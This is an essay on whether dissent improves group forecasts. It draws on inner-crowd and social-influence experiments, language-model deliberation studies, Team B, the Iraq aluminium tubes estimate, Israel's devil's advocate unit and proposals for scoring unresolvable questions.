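People can also try to disagree with themselves. The average of one person's two guesses is often more accurate than either guess, but the second guess tends to stay close to the first. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022), in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, asked people to make the second guess as a friend they often disagree with would. In five experiments with 6,425 people, this made the average more accurate than an ordinary second guess did. Imagining a friend they usually agree with didn't help, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*.

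Imagining a disagreeing friend made people's averages worse when the correct answer was near the end of the scale, as when they were asked what percentage of American adults own a mobile phone (95%). In a hypothetical case, if your first guess is 90% and your friend would say 60%, the average is 75%, which is 20 points off instead of 5.

Fiechter then argued, in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models* (2024), that the overall benefit was illusory. The original analysis had not accounted for the method helping on some questions and hurting on others, so it overstated how well the result would generalize to new questions.

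Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, largely accepted this. They ran three new experiments with 2,884 people and far more questions, such as what percentage of the world's tea China produces. Imagining a disagreeing friend made people's guesses more varied. Their two guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 18% to 22% for ordinary second guesses. Averaging the two guesses also reduced error more with the friend in all three experiments, but the difference was statistically reliable in only one. The results depended on how hard the question was. The table gives the number of questions on which imagining a disagreeing friend did better than making an ordinary second guess.

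| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest questions | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 5 of 15 |
| Hardest questions | 20 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 13 of 15 |

"Hard" here means that people's first guesses were far from the right answer, and arithmetic explains much of the pattern. If the answer is 50% and your first guess is 55%, a second guess improves the average only if it falls between 35% and 55%. If your first guess is 70%, anything from 0% to 70% improves it. When you are badly wrong, almost any different answer helps, so it may not matter whether you imagined your friend's reasoning. Van de Calseyde and Efendić say they can't tell whether people imagined it.

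*Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* reports a similar pattern for conversations. In two experiments, 807 adults made 4,564 predictions, discussed each one with a language model that either supported or criticised their reasoning, and then predicted again. When the first prediction was wrong, people who talked to the critical model became more accurate than those who talked to the supportive one. When the first prediction was already accurate, talking to a model made the second one worse.

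So dissent can do harm when the consensus is right, a case the hidden-profile experiment could not test. A group that wants to save dissent for hard questions can't know in advance which ones it will get wrong, but it can see how much its members disagree. Van de Calseyde and Efendić got similar results when they counted a question as hard if first guesses varied widely, so a group probably gains more from another contrary view when its members' private forecasts differ a lot than when they nearly match. The exception is a group whose members agree because they share a mistake.

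### When people move towards each other

Discussion also makes opinions more alike. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, had 144 students estimate facts about Switzerland several times and showed some of them the others' answers between rounds. Those students' estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group's answer did not become more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how members of a group with a shared bias move towards the most common answers, so the group appears to agree on a value that may be far from the truth.

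Whether this changes the group's average depends on who revises their estimate. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 20. They say 20, 30 and 70, so their mean is 40. After seeing the mean, each person who is willing to revise moves halfway towards it.

| Who refuses to move | Estimates afterwards | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30, 35, 55 | 40 |
| The accurate member | 20, 35, 55 | 36.7 |
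| The dissenter who said 70 | 30, 35, 70 | 45 |

If everyone in a discussion moves their forecast the same proportion of the way toward the group's mean, the mean doesn't change. It becomes more accurate if the people who know most move least, and less accurate if the person furthest from the rest of the group moves least, even when nobody trusts that person more than anyone else.

A confident dissenter can do more damage if her colleagues follow her. In the election example, where the result was 250 seats, adding the dissenter's forecast of 190 to forecasts of 270, 280 and 290 cut the group's error from 30 seats to 7.5. But suppose she persuades each colleague to move halfway to her forecast before the group takes its average. Their forecasts become 230, 235 and 240, the group's mean falls to 223.75, and its error rises to about 26 seats, nearly as large as it was without her. According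 to *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions*, earlier research has found that seeing how confident other people are can lead people to change their predictions for the worse.

In many groups, though, people listen too little. In studies of pairs, Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011, *Two to Tango*) found that people gave too little weight to their partner's estimate, especially when it was very different from their own. That protects a group from a persuasive member who is wrong, but it also means that a dissenter with good evidence may have to argue hard to have any effect.

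Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people to explain why influence helps crowds in some studies and harms them in others. They found that the effect depends on the combination of how much a few people dominate and how the first estimates are spread out. Guesses at quantities often include a few enormous ones, as *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* found for most of its 32 questions. Suppose five people guess the size of a protest at 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 400,000. The mean is 100,000. If the group instead defers to one member at random, it will probably end up with 40,000 or less. That would be closer than the mean if the crowd was 30,000 strong, but further off if it was 100,000.

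Exchanging estimates can help even a group whose members share a party's biases. In *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola (2019) asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which the parties tend to give different answers, and showed people only the estimates of others in their own party. The groups became more accurate and the parties' answers moved closer together. Agreement within a party doesn't always make its members more extreme. But these people exchanged only numbers, without the speeches, loyalties and reputations of a real party meeting.

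### Talking together and forecasting separately

Teams in the Good Judgment Project discussed their questions at length without having to agree. Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues studied 982 of the project's participants in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (2018). The randomly assigned teams had 12 to 15 members, who shared their reasoning in an online forum, mostly under pseudonyms. Each member entered their own forecast, so anyone who disagreed with the team could forecast differently. When the question closed, everybody could see who had been right.

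Ordinary teams were only slightly more accurate than individuals. The "top teams", which the project formed from the best 2% of the previous year's forecasters, were much more accurate. To find out whether teamwork contributed to this, Horowitz and colleagues compared people who had just qualified for a top team with people who had just missed. The two groups were almost equally skilled, but those who received an invitation did about a quarter of a standard deviation better the next year. The invitation also brought training and a flattering title, so discussion may not explain all of the improvement.

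Members of the top teams shared the discussion more evenly. On a typical question, their most talkative member posted about four times as often as the average member. In the other teams, the most talkative member posted at least eight times as often as the average on around half of the questions. Teams in which more people commented were also more accurate, at least until about 40% of the members were taking part. Among top teams, forecasters did best when their comments combined their own analysis with a response to their teammates. These are correlations, and good forecasters may simply enjoy explaining themselves. Horowitz and colleagues also didn't measure dissent directly, although the training some teams received encouraged them to look for dissenting views.

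Groups could still use this design to benefit from a dissenter's arguments without being misled by her forecast. Each member writes down a forecast, the group discusses its reasons, and each member then writes down a second forecast. The first set records members' independent views, and the second includes anything they learned from the discussion. Over a series of questions, the group can check which set is more accurate.

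### Language models that read each other's forecasts

Schneider and Schramm (2025) tried this procedure on language models in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus and three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5. In groups of three, the models forecast each question separately, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. Some groups contained one of each model, and others contained three copies of the same one. In some groups every model received the same background information, and in others each received a different part of it, as in a hidden profile.

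The table gives the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is a version of the log score in which lower is better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.693.

| Group | Before reading | After reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 |
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 |
| Same model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 |
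| Same model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 |

Groups of different models improved by about 4%, and groups of identical models got slightly worse. Only the improvement for different models with the same information was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would not have been if Schneider and Schramm had corrected for four comparisons. They suggest that copies of a model share its mistakes, so a copy's reasoning adds nothing new.

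The experiment can't show whether the models were pooling facts, as the students on the airline committee had to. The background information did not make even a single model's forecasts significantly more accurate, so there was little worth pooling. No model in these groups was assigned to disagree. The models differed because different companies had built them. In their first forecasts, before any discussion, groups of different models beat groups of identical ones by 0.042 with different information and 0.024 with the same information, a larger gain than they then made by reading each other's work.

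## Organised dissent in intelligence agencies

Some governments arrange for dissent within their intelligence agencies. American agencies give the president an agreed judgement in joint reports called National Intelligence Estimates, and an agency that disagrees can add its own view. Israel's military intelligence has a permanent unit whose job is to argue with the rest of the organisation. Both governments have opened some of their files, so we can compare what the dissenters said with what happened.

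### Team B

In the mid-1970s, President Gerald Ford's outside advisers on intelligence thought the official estimates understated the Soviet Union's expansion of its nuclear forces. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), they asked for a rival assessment in 1975. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put them off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Three groups of outsiders then studied the same secret data as the official analysts. Two worked on technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims and is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

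The official analysts thought Soviet leaders wanted at least equality with the United States and would take an advantage if they could, but considered clear superiority unrealistic. In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), which the CIA later declassified, Team B argued that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983. It accused the official analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. It also forecast that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984.

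The real number was 235. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, concluded in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of a CIA history, that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. Team B described a relentless military build-up, but Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and didn't raise it for nine years. Ten years after the report, Mikhail Gorbachev was calling for radical disarmament.

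Some of Team B's reasoning was also bad. Garthoff notes that it had no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and found this lack of evidence ominous. But if finding such evidence would have raised the probability of a breakthrough, then looking and not finding any must lower it, if only slightly.

The dissent reached decision-makers through formal debates and the newspapers. The agencies sent fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents. Somebody then leaked the conclusions, and a press article in December 1976 reported that Team B had reversed the official estimate. The Senate committee found that this was untrue. Garthoff thinks that the exercise had little direct effect on the estimates, beyond making some CIA statements more equivocal and encouraging the military agencies, which already took a darker view. Any change it made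 to the official judgement on Soviet aims seems to have made that judgement slightly worse.

The two technical groups did better, perhaps because data can settle an argument about missile accuracy more easily than one about a government's intentions. The Senate committee found real give and take in their meetings and called their contribution constructive.

### Was Team B a bad idea or a bad team?

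The advisers had a reason to be unhappy with the official estimates. Garthoff's history gives several forecasts of the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles, including those of the US Air Force, whose intelligence branch usually dissented in favour of a higher figure:

| Year of forecast | Official estimate | Air Force dissent | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | Up to 1,150 by mid-1965 | 209 in both years |
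| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 600–900 by mid-1970 | 1,371 in mid-1970 |

In 1961 the official forecast was too high, and the Air Force's was much higher still. In 1964 the official forecast was much too low, and the Air Force's higher forecast was closer. Averaging the two would have been less accurate than the official forecast in 1961 and more accurate in 1964. The Air Force's record up to 1961 would have given analysts good reason to ignore its 1964 dissent, but ignoring it would have been a mistake.

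Senator Malcolm Wallop, in his separate views on the Senate report, complained that the committee had refused to judge which side was right. He thought nobody could assess the quality of an argument without asking whether it was true. He had a point, although in 1978 nobody could yet check a forecast of how many bombers there would be in 1984.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended Team B's one-sided membership. He argued that if the aim was to find out why past estimates had been too low, it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with them, just as a similar panel in 1962 might have consisted of people who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) is also sympathetic, and argues that some of the analytical pitfalls Team B described still affect American assessments.

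Moynihan's argument justifies using such a panel to collect objections, but not treating its conclusion as evidence. Team B wrote in its report that the organisers had deliberately selected members known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Their conclusion was therefore predictable whatever the data contained, like an automatic contrarian's forecast. Only their specific arguments could be useful, and most of those turned out to be wrong.

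### The aluminium tubes

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies completed an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, unusually quickly in the view of several analysts involved. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it (Federation of American Scientists, *Key Judgments*, 2002). Most of the agencies thought Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. An important part of their evidence was its attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they believed were for uranium-enrichment centrifuges.

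The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed. It thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets and found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear weapons programme. Fox News' *White House Releases Iraq WMD Report* recounts that INR also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Department of Energy, which had the government's centrifuge specialists, also doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges but accepted on other grounds that Iraq had restarted the programme.

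INR's dissent, the most admired in recent American intelligence, was right about Iraq's nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had abandoned the programme in 1991. They also found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but INR had not dissented from the mistaken consensus that Iraq had them.

INR's view reached officials in a text box at the end of the main conclusions, but it had no visible effect on those conclusions. Newspapers reported some of the doubts about the tubes in September 2002, but the government's own account played them down. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the secret estimate with the version the government published that October, and found that the published version left out the dissents of INR, the Energy Department and the Air Force. Readers learned only that some specialists thought the tubes were probably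 for conventional weapons. The government had also removed words that expressed uncertainty. For example, it cut "We judge" from "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" (biological weapons). A Parliament of Australia document marks the missing passages line by line.

President George W. Bush repeated the African uranium claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003. The White House released INR's dissent that July, four months after the invasion began.

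This case fails the third condition for useful dissent, that the group gives each view roughly the weight it deserves. Printing a dissent next to the majority's conclusion leaves the reader to weigh them. A busy minister will probably count agencies, and by that count INR was a small bureau alone against the rest. But agencies that rely on the same few reports are not independent, and the people who knew most about centrifuges agreed with INR about the tubes. An estimate that gave a probability for each possible use of the tubes, with extra weight to the specialists' views, would have looked much less certain.

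The analysts had been "on solid ground" in how they reached their judgements, according to an official defence of the estimate that ProCon reprints.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised Israel, whose military intelligence had thought war unlikely. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended changes, and the military set up a small unit inside its intelligence directorate to challenge the directorate's assessments. Israelis call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite seems more likely. After the same war, CIA director William Colby wanted something similar in Washington, but according to the CIA journal article *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, nobody ever decided to set it up.

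Three former officers describe the unit's work in a Hebrew book whose title means "The Devil's Advocate" (Even, Kashi and Israel, in *פרקליט השטן*). They warn that the accounts give their own side of the story. The first case concerns southern Lebanon, which Israel occupied in the 1990s while losing a growing number of soldiers. Military intelligence held that if Israel withdrew without Syria's agreement, the militant group Hezbollah would follow Israeli troops to the border and attack northern Israel. In March 1998 the unit argued that attacks would instead fall sharply for at least a few years, because Hezbollah and Syria would not risk losing what they had just won.

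The heads of military intelligence discussed the paper at several meetings and rejected it. The unit tried again in 1999 and 2000. Israel withdrew in May 2000, and attacks across the border did fall. Hezbollah concentrated on a disputed strip of land until 2006, when it captured two soldiers and a war followed. The forecast was for "the coming years", so it seems fair to call it correct.

The unit's papers had a better reception in the office of Ehud Barak, who became prime minister in 1999, and his military secretary brought them to his attention. But Barak had already decided that Israel would leave Lebanon by July 2000, with or without an agreement. The dissent supported what he already wanted to do, so it may have made him more confident without changing his actions.

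This case also mixes authentic and contrived dissent. The unit writes contrary papers as an exercise, and its head may write one without believing it, but in this case he did believe it. The format still made his argument easier to dismiss, and his opponents used the unit's lack of hard evidence against it in meetings. The unit had little intelligence on what Hezbollah planned, so it had reasoned from what Hezbollah stood to gain or lose.

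The second case went worse. In April 2003 Colonel Shlomo Kashi, the unit's head, asked naval intelligence officers on a course he was teaching whether Hezbollah might have missiles that could hit Israeli ships. The accepted answer was no. Kashi pointed out that Iran made such missiles and gave Hezbollah almost everything it asked for, and that Hezbollah was unlikely to refuse them. He then searched the files and found several reports that Hezbollah already had them, some of which suggested the model was the C-802. He wrote to the navy's intelligence researchers but got no reply.

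On 14 July 2006 a missile hit the Israeli warship *Hanit* and killed four of its crew. The navy's researchers had drafted an answer in 2003 but never sent it. They wrote that they knew of the reports and that it made no sense for Iran to give such an advanced weapon to a terrorist organisation. Kashi had checked every month for new information and found none, but he hadn't pressed the navy again.

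### Before 7 October 2023

By 2023 the unit had lost much of its standing. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that the army had cut the unit's staff and lowered its commander's rank, and that the unit no longer mattered much. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* reports that it had a handful of staff.

Israeli leaders and intelligence chiefs believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet. The head of the army's Devil's Advocate Unit disputed this four times in one week, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He circulated papers on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual assessment meeting on the 26th, and made the same case the next day in front of the head of military intelligence. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the Palestinian Authority, its rival, was showing signs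 of recovery and Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia. He said the papers went to all the decision-makers in the army and government. On 7 October Hamas invaded southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people.

He deserves credit for this, with two reservations. The account comes from a letter he wrote that December, after the attack, though the dates of the papers should be easy to check. He also predicted a confrontation, which could have meant rocket fire, which Israel had faced many times, rather than an invasion. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Israeli military's own inquiries, published in 2025, identified the main failure as not considering a mass invasion at all. Hamas had come close to launching one three times since April 2022, and Israeli intelligence found out only during the war.

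The closest warning came from someone with no official role as a dissenter. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had studied Hamas's training exercises. Lawfare reports that she wrote three warnings to her superiors over six months in 2023. In the last, an email that IDA quotes, she told senior officers that Hamas's plan no longer existed only on paper. A lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

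On the night before the attack, Israeli officers noticed unusual activity in Gaza. According to a Military Intelligence investigation quoted in Israel Hayom (2026), analysts took it for an exercise, or for Hamas preparing for an Israeli move. Senior officers agreed that the chance of an attack in the coming hours was "very low, almost zero". Both explanations were reasonable in themselves, and both fitted the belief that Hamas was deterred, which the unit had tried to change ten days earlier.

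*Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that the worldviews and priorities of political leaders determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore the warnings they receive. This fits both Israeli cases, since Barak wanted to leave Lebanon and the government in 2023 did not want to hear that its policy towards Gaza had failed. If the paper is right, a larger unit with a more senior commander might have made little difference.

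### Ritual and false alarms

The American political scientist Richard Betts had predicted much of this in 1978. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, he argued that reorganising intelligence agencies can't prevent their worst failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and leaders often dismiss correct warnings. He judged that the usual remedies, including devil's advocates, were either impractical, because leaders have too little time, or likely to create new problems while solving old ones.

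He objects that the job of official devil's advocate tends to become a ritual. Everyone knows that the holder has to disagree, so they listen politely and carry on. Able and ambitious officials prefer other posts, which makes the holder even easier to dismiss. A devil's advocate who does the job properly will usually be wrong, because if the dissents were usually right, the agency would have changed its mind long ago. Each wrong dissent makes the next one less persuasive. Laboratory groups also seem to think harder about sincere dissent than about role-played dissent.

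Betts saw a similar problem with warnings. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and people stop reacting after enough of them. In May 1973 Israel partly mobilised for a war that didn't come. The head of military intelligence had thought the danger slight, and being right in May made him more confident in October.

When attacks are rare, a dissenting unit can catch most of them and still be wrong in most of its warnings. In a hypothetical case, an enemy attacks in 10 months out of 1,000. The unit warns before eight of the ten attacks and in 10% of the 990 quiet months, which makes 99 false alarms, so about 7% of its warnings are right. If it lowers its threshold and warns before nine attacks and in 30% of quiet months, it catches one more attack but adds 198 false alarms, and only about 3% of its warnings are right.

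Yet the first unit is useful, because its warning raises the chance of an attack from 1% to about 7%. That is more than enough reason for small precautions such as moving a few more companies to the border. Betts's problem arises when leaders ask whether the warning is true, decide (correctly) that it probably isn't, and do nothing. A dissenter who says "this is probably wrong, but the chance of an attack is seven times higher than usual" gives them something they can act on. It also gives them an easy excuse not to act, and I doubt that many commanders would have moved troops for a 7% chance in the week of a public holiday.

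### What the evaluations measured

The former heads of the Israeli unit think accuracy is the wrong test, because the unit exists to change how analysts think. They point out that if their few officers had been more accurate than the whole research division, the army should have replaced the division with them. They also argue that the unit costs so little that it needs to be right only a few times. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the same book, endorses a similar view, that the unit succeeds if it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, whether or not its own assessments come true. The book also found that the unit's influence depended heavily on how much the head of military intelligence trusted its commander.

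A dissenter does not need to be more accurate than the group to be useful, but the group should become more accurate when the dissenter takes part. A unit that stimulates debate without improving any assessment is not worth even a small budget. To find out whether dissent improves its assessments, an agency would have to record its probabilities before and after hearing the dissent, and score both sets for accuracy.

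Agencies have seldom done this. A declassified CIA essay, *On the Accuracy*, argued that a statistical tally of the national estimates would mean little, like a professional baseball team's average against amateurs, because most of the judgements were too easy. That is a fair objection to a single overall score, but it doesn't apply to comparing two forecasts on the same questions, because the questions are equally easy for both.

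Most evaluations look at process rather than accuracy. The Senate committee that reviewed Team B examined who took part and how they argued, but declined to judge who was right. A 2016 RAND Corporation study of American intelligence reports found that those using structured techniques, which include devil's advocacy, covered a wider range of outcomes. That may be a good thing, but a report can list more possibilities and still put too little probability on the one that happens.

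Researchers have tested the accuracy of one method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. Analysts list several explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them, looking for evidence that counts against an explanation. This is a way of making analysts dissent from their own first idea. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave a probability problem to intelligence analysts, some of whom had just trained in the method and used it. The analysts who hadn't were slightly more accurate.

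The researchers did reduce the average error, by 61%, when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged several analysts' answers. This was one exercise with an artificial problem, so it can't show how the method agencies teach performs on a real question about a foreign government. Still, agencies have taught that method for decades, and they have much less evidence for it than for averaging.

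Even less evidence supports red teams, groups that argue from an adversary's side or attack a plan. Team B was an unusual red team because we can check so many of its claims.

### The dissenters nobody remembers

INR's dissent on Iraq is famous because the consensus was disastrously wrong. After a failure, investigators, authors and journalists look for somebody who saw it coming. They rarely go back to an estimate that proved right to find out who objected.

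Suppose that agencies make 1,000 yes-or-no judgements and get 900 right. Somebody dissents in half of the 100 failures, and in 30% of the successes:

| | Somebody dissented | Nobody dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Consensus right | 270 | 630 |

Only 50 of the 320 dissents (16%) were right, but investigators who look only at failures will see just those 50. As with the independent dissenter in the earlier example, the dissents are still a useful warning, because the consensus is wrong 16% of the time when somebody objects and 7% when nobody does.

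Garthoff records that during the missile gap scare of the late 1950s, when the Air Force greatly exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles, the State Department's intelligence office (INR) went nearly as far. The Army and Navy gave lower estimates, which were closer to the truth. Few people now cite INR's record or that of the Army and Navy when they argue about whom to believe.

In one case, dissent made an estimate worse. Around 1950 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would not necessarily attack even if it acquired 200 atomic bombs. The State Department's intelligence office and all the military ones objected, and within two months the CIA gave in and revised its view. The Soviet Union went on to build far more than 200 bombs and never attacked.

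Team B is a partial exception. People remember its dissent even though it was mistaken, perhaps because it leaked and because some of its members, such as Paul Wolfowitz, later held high office. American intelligence estimates could help correct the bias, because they recorded dissents when the agencies made them, before anyone knew who was right. The government has declassified many of the Cold War estimates, so a historian could count how often the dissenters were right and how often their agencies listened.

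## Political questions that cannot be scored

Historians can check old forecasts of Soviet missile numbers against counts of the missiles that were built, but they can't check whether the Soviet Union would have lasted longer under a different American president. A dissenter who argues about the second kind of question may never find out whether she was right.

### Why some questions never get a score

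| Type of question | Political example | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Would the United States have invaded Iraq if Al Gore had been president? | Nobody can observe the other history |
| Distant outcome | Will there be a nuclear war by 2097? | The answer comes too late to help |
| Single rare event | Will terrorists set off a nuclear weapon next year? | One result says little about a small probability |
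| Vague terms | Did the 2015 deal with Iran "effectively ensure" that it would become a nuclear state? | Both sides can claim to have been right |
| Dispute about causes | Would a national mask mandate have reduced Covid deaths? | Mandates and deaths affect each other |
| Dispute about values | How much unemployment is worth accepting to lower inflation? | No event settles it |

The Iraq example comes from a reader's comment on Sumner's Econlib post about Caplan's bets. Many Democrats believe Gore would not have invaded Iraq. The reader described a book in which Frank Harvey argued that the 9/11 attacks would have forced Gore into much the same decision, and that regime change in Iraq was already official policy when Gore was vice-president.

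When a political question cannot be scored, people tend to answer it according to their politics. In the early 1990s Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to think it would, and liberals tended to think it wouldn't. As Tetlock (2015) recalled in *Edge Master Class 2015*, the answers matched ideology so closely that the question could have been part of a test of ideology. He compared such arguments to experiments in which you get to invent the data for the control group.

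Long-range forecasts can eventually be scored, but often not well. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that people had often worded old long-range forecasts too loosely to be judged and had rarely said how confident they were. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if a government stops collecting the relevant data.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to score because nearly all of them look good. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of nuclear terrorism at 0.1% a year and another at 1%. After a century without an attack, the evidence would favour the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1. Tetlock suggests checking whether an analyst's forecasts are at least consistent with each other. If the risk is 1% in every year, independently of the other years, the risk over a century is 63%. An analyst who says 1% for next year and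 5% for the century has made a mistake, unless she expects the risk to fall sharply. But both analysts could pass this test, although at least one of them is wrong.

Vague terms are the easiest problem to fix. Caplan tried to bet against John Podhoretz, who had said that the Iran deal "effectively ensures" a nuclear-armed Iran within ten years, but Podhoretz didn't take the bet. If Iran had enough uranium for a bomb but hadn't built one, both could have claimed to be right. A precise definition prevents this, but it may leave out something people care about. For example, Israel doesn't count as nuclear under a definition that requires an official declaration and a verifiable test.

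People who forecast well can still be wrong about causes. Suppose a mask mandate would cut deaths by 10%, but a government would impose one only in a bad year. A forecaster might then expect 450,000 deaths in a year with a mandate, instead of the 500,000 there would have been without it, and 300,000 in a year with no mandate. Both forecasts could be accurate, but anyone who subtracted one from the other would wrongly conclude that the mandate causes 150,000 deaths.

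Questions about values have no outcome against which to score an answer. Sumner accepts that a market can't decide what counts as a good economic outcome. He suggests that the philosopher Richard Rorty might have let people bet on values, with a poll in fifty years deciding who won. But the poll would measure only what people had come to believe, and anyone who thought future opinion would be mistaken would have to bet against her own view to win.

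### What a group can no longer learn

A group can tell whether a dissenter improves its average forecast only if it knows how large its own errors are, how large hers are, and how strongly the two are correlated. When nobody knows the correct answer, the group can measure only how far her forecast is from everyone else's, and it can't tell from that distance whether she is correcting a shared mistake or making one of her own.

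In the Greenland example, including the dissenter's 70% helps the group if the right figure is 40% and harms it equally if the right figure is 25%. Without a record on similar questions, the group can only guess which figure is closer to the truth.

Contribution weighting doesn't work either, because nobody can score the group's forecast with and without a particular member. A group can still take a plain average, but the answer then depends on whom it invites, and the group can't discover that it invited the wrong mix. If five of the six historians at a conference are conservatives, they will probably conclude that Reagan mattered a great deal, whereas a conference with five liberals will probably conclude the opposite.

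Wrong answers to these questions can also last as long as people want to believe them, because no bet on them can be settled. Sumner mentions people who bet that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases after 2008 would cause high inflation. They lost, and anyone can now hold the mistake against them. Nobody can lose a bet in this way about what would have happened without Reagan.

### No market to consult

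Sumner's argument runs into difficulty here because he relies on markets to identify the consensus. AN, a commenter on his blog, objected that the vast majority of beliefs have no market to measure them. Another commenter, Philo, pointed out that there will never be a prediction market in whether God exists or whether utilitarianism is true. He said that on such matters you can consult other people's arguments but must finally rely on your own judgement.

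Caplan thought it circular to explain his winning bets by a market that did not exist. He credits two habits instead. He starts from long-run averages and treats the latest news as a distraction, so before a bet about unemployment he looked at all the figures since 1948. He also looks for people who take exaggerated language literally and offers them a bet.

Sumner answered that where there is no market, you look at what the most qualified experts think. He also replied that the consensus would have used the same forecasting method as Caplan, and that he himself had almost always expected Caplan to win. This may be true, but nobody can score a counterfactual claim about the forecast a market would have produced if one had existed.

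AN doubted that the experts deserved this trust. He thought that academic economists succeed by appealing to other economists and to powerful politicians, and that nothing forces their consensus to match reality. He argued that if they understood the economy, they could get rich. Sumner replied that almost nobody can beat the market except by luck, so economists' failure to get rich doesn't show that they misunderstand the economy. He also thought that most economists could pass a lie detector test while denying monetary offset. AN said that lying wasn't the issue. In his view, people become macroeconomists because they already believe that economic policy works, and they prefer to go on thinking that their work matters.

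AN has the stronger argument here, because an opinion can be sincere and still biased. A dissenter can learn from Sumner's answer what the consensus is, and so that she is in a minority, but she also needs a reason to trust the consensus before she can say it is probably right. On scorable questions, that reason can be the experts' record. On other questions she has to go by their qualifications, and in Tetlock's twenty-year study education and experience did not predict accuracy.

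### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Researchers have proposed several substitutes for a score. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Reciprocal Scoring* recruiting forecasters with strong records and dividing them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Forecasters earn more the closer their forecasts are to the other team's median. If they expect the other team to work hard and come close to the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

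In their example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, they have to do it too to win. The example assumes that everyone who models the problem carefully reaches the same answer, so it cannot include a well-informed dissenter.

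Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities such as the oil price and the temperature in New York at the end of June 2021. They offered some participants prizes for forecasting close to the outcome and others prizes for forecasting close to the predictions of a panel of superforecasters. The rest could win a prize only in a lottery. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

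| Prize for | Error of central forecasts | Error of full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did about as well as people who tried to match reality, though slightly worse on the full range. However, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this did not really test reciprocal scoring, because participants predicted a separate panel of experts instead of one another.

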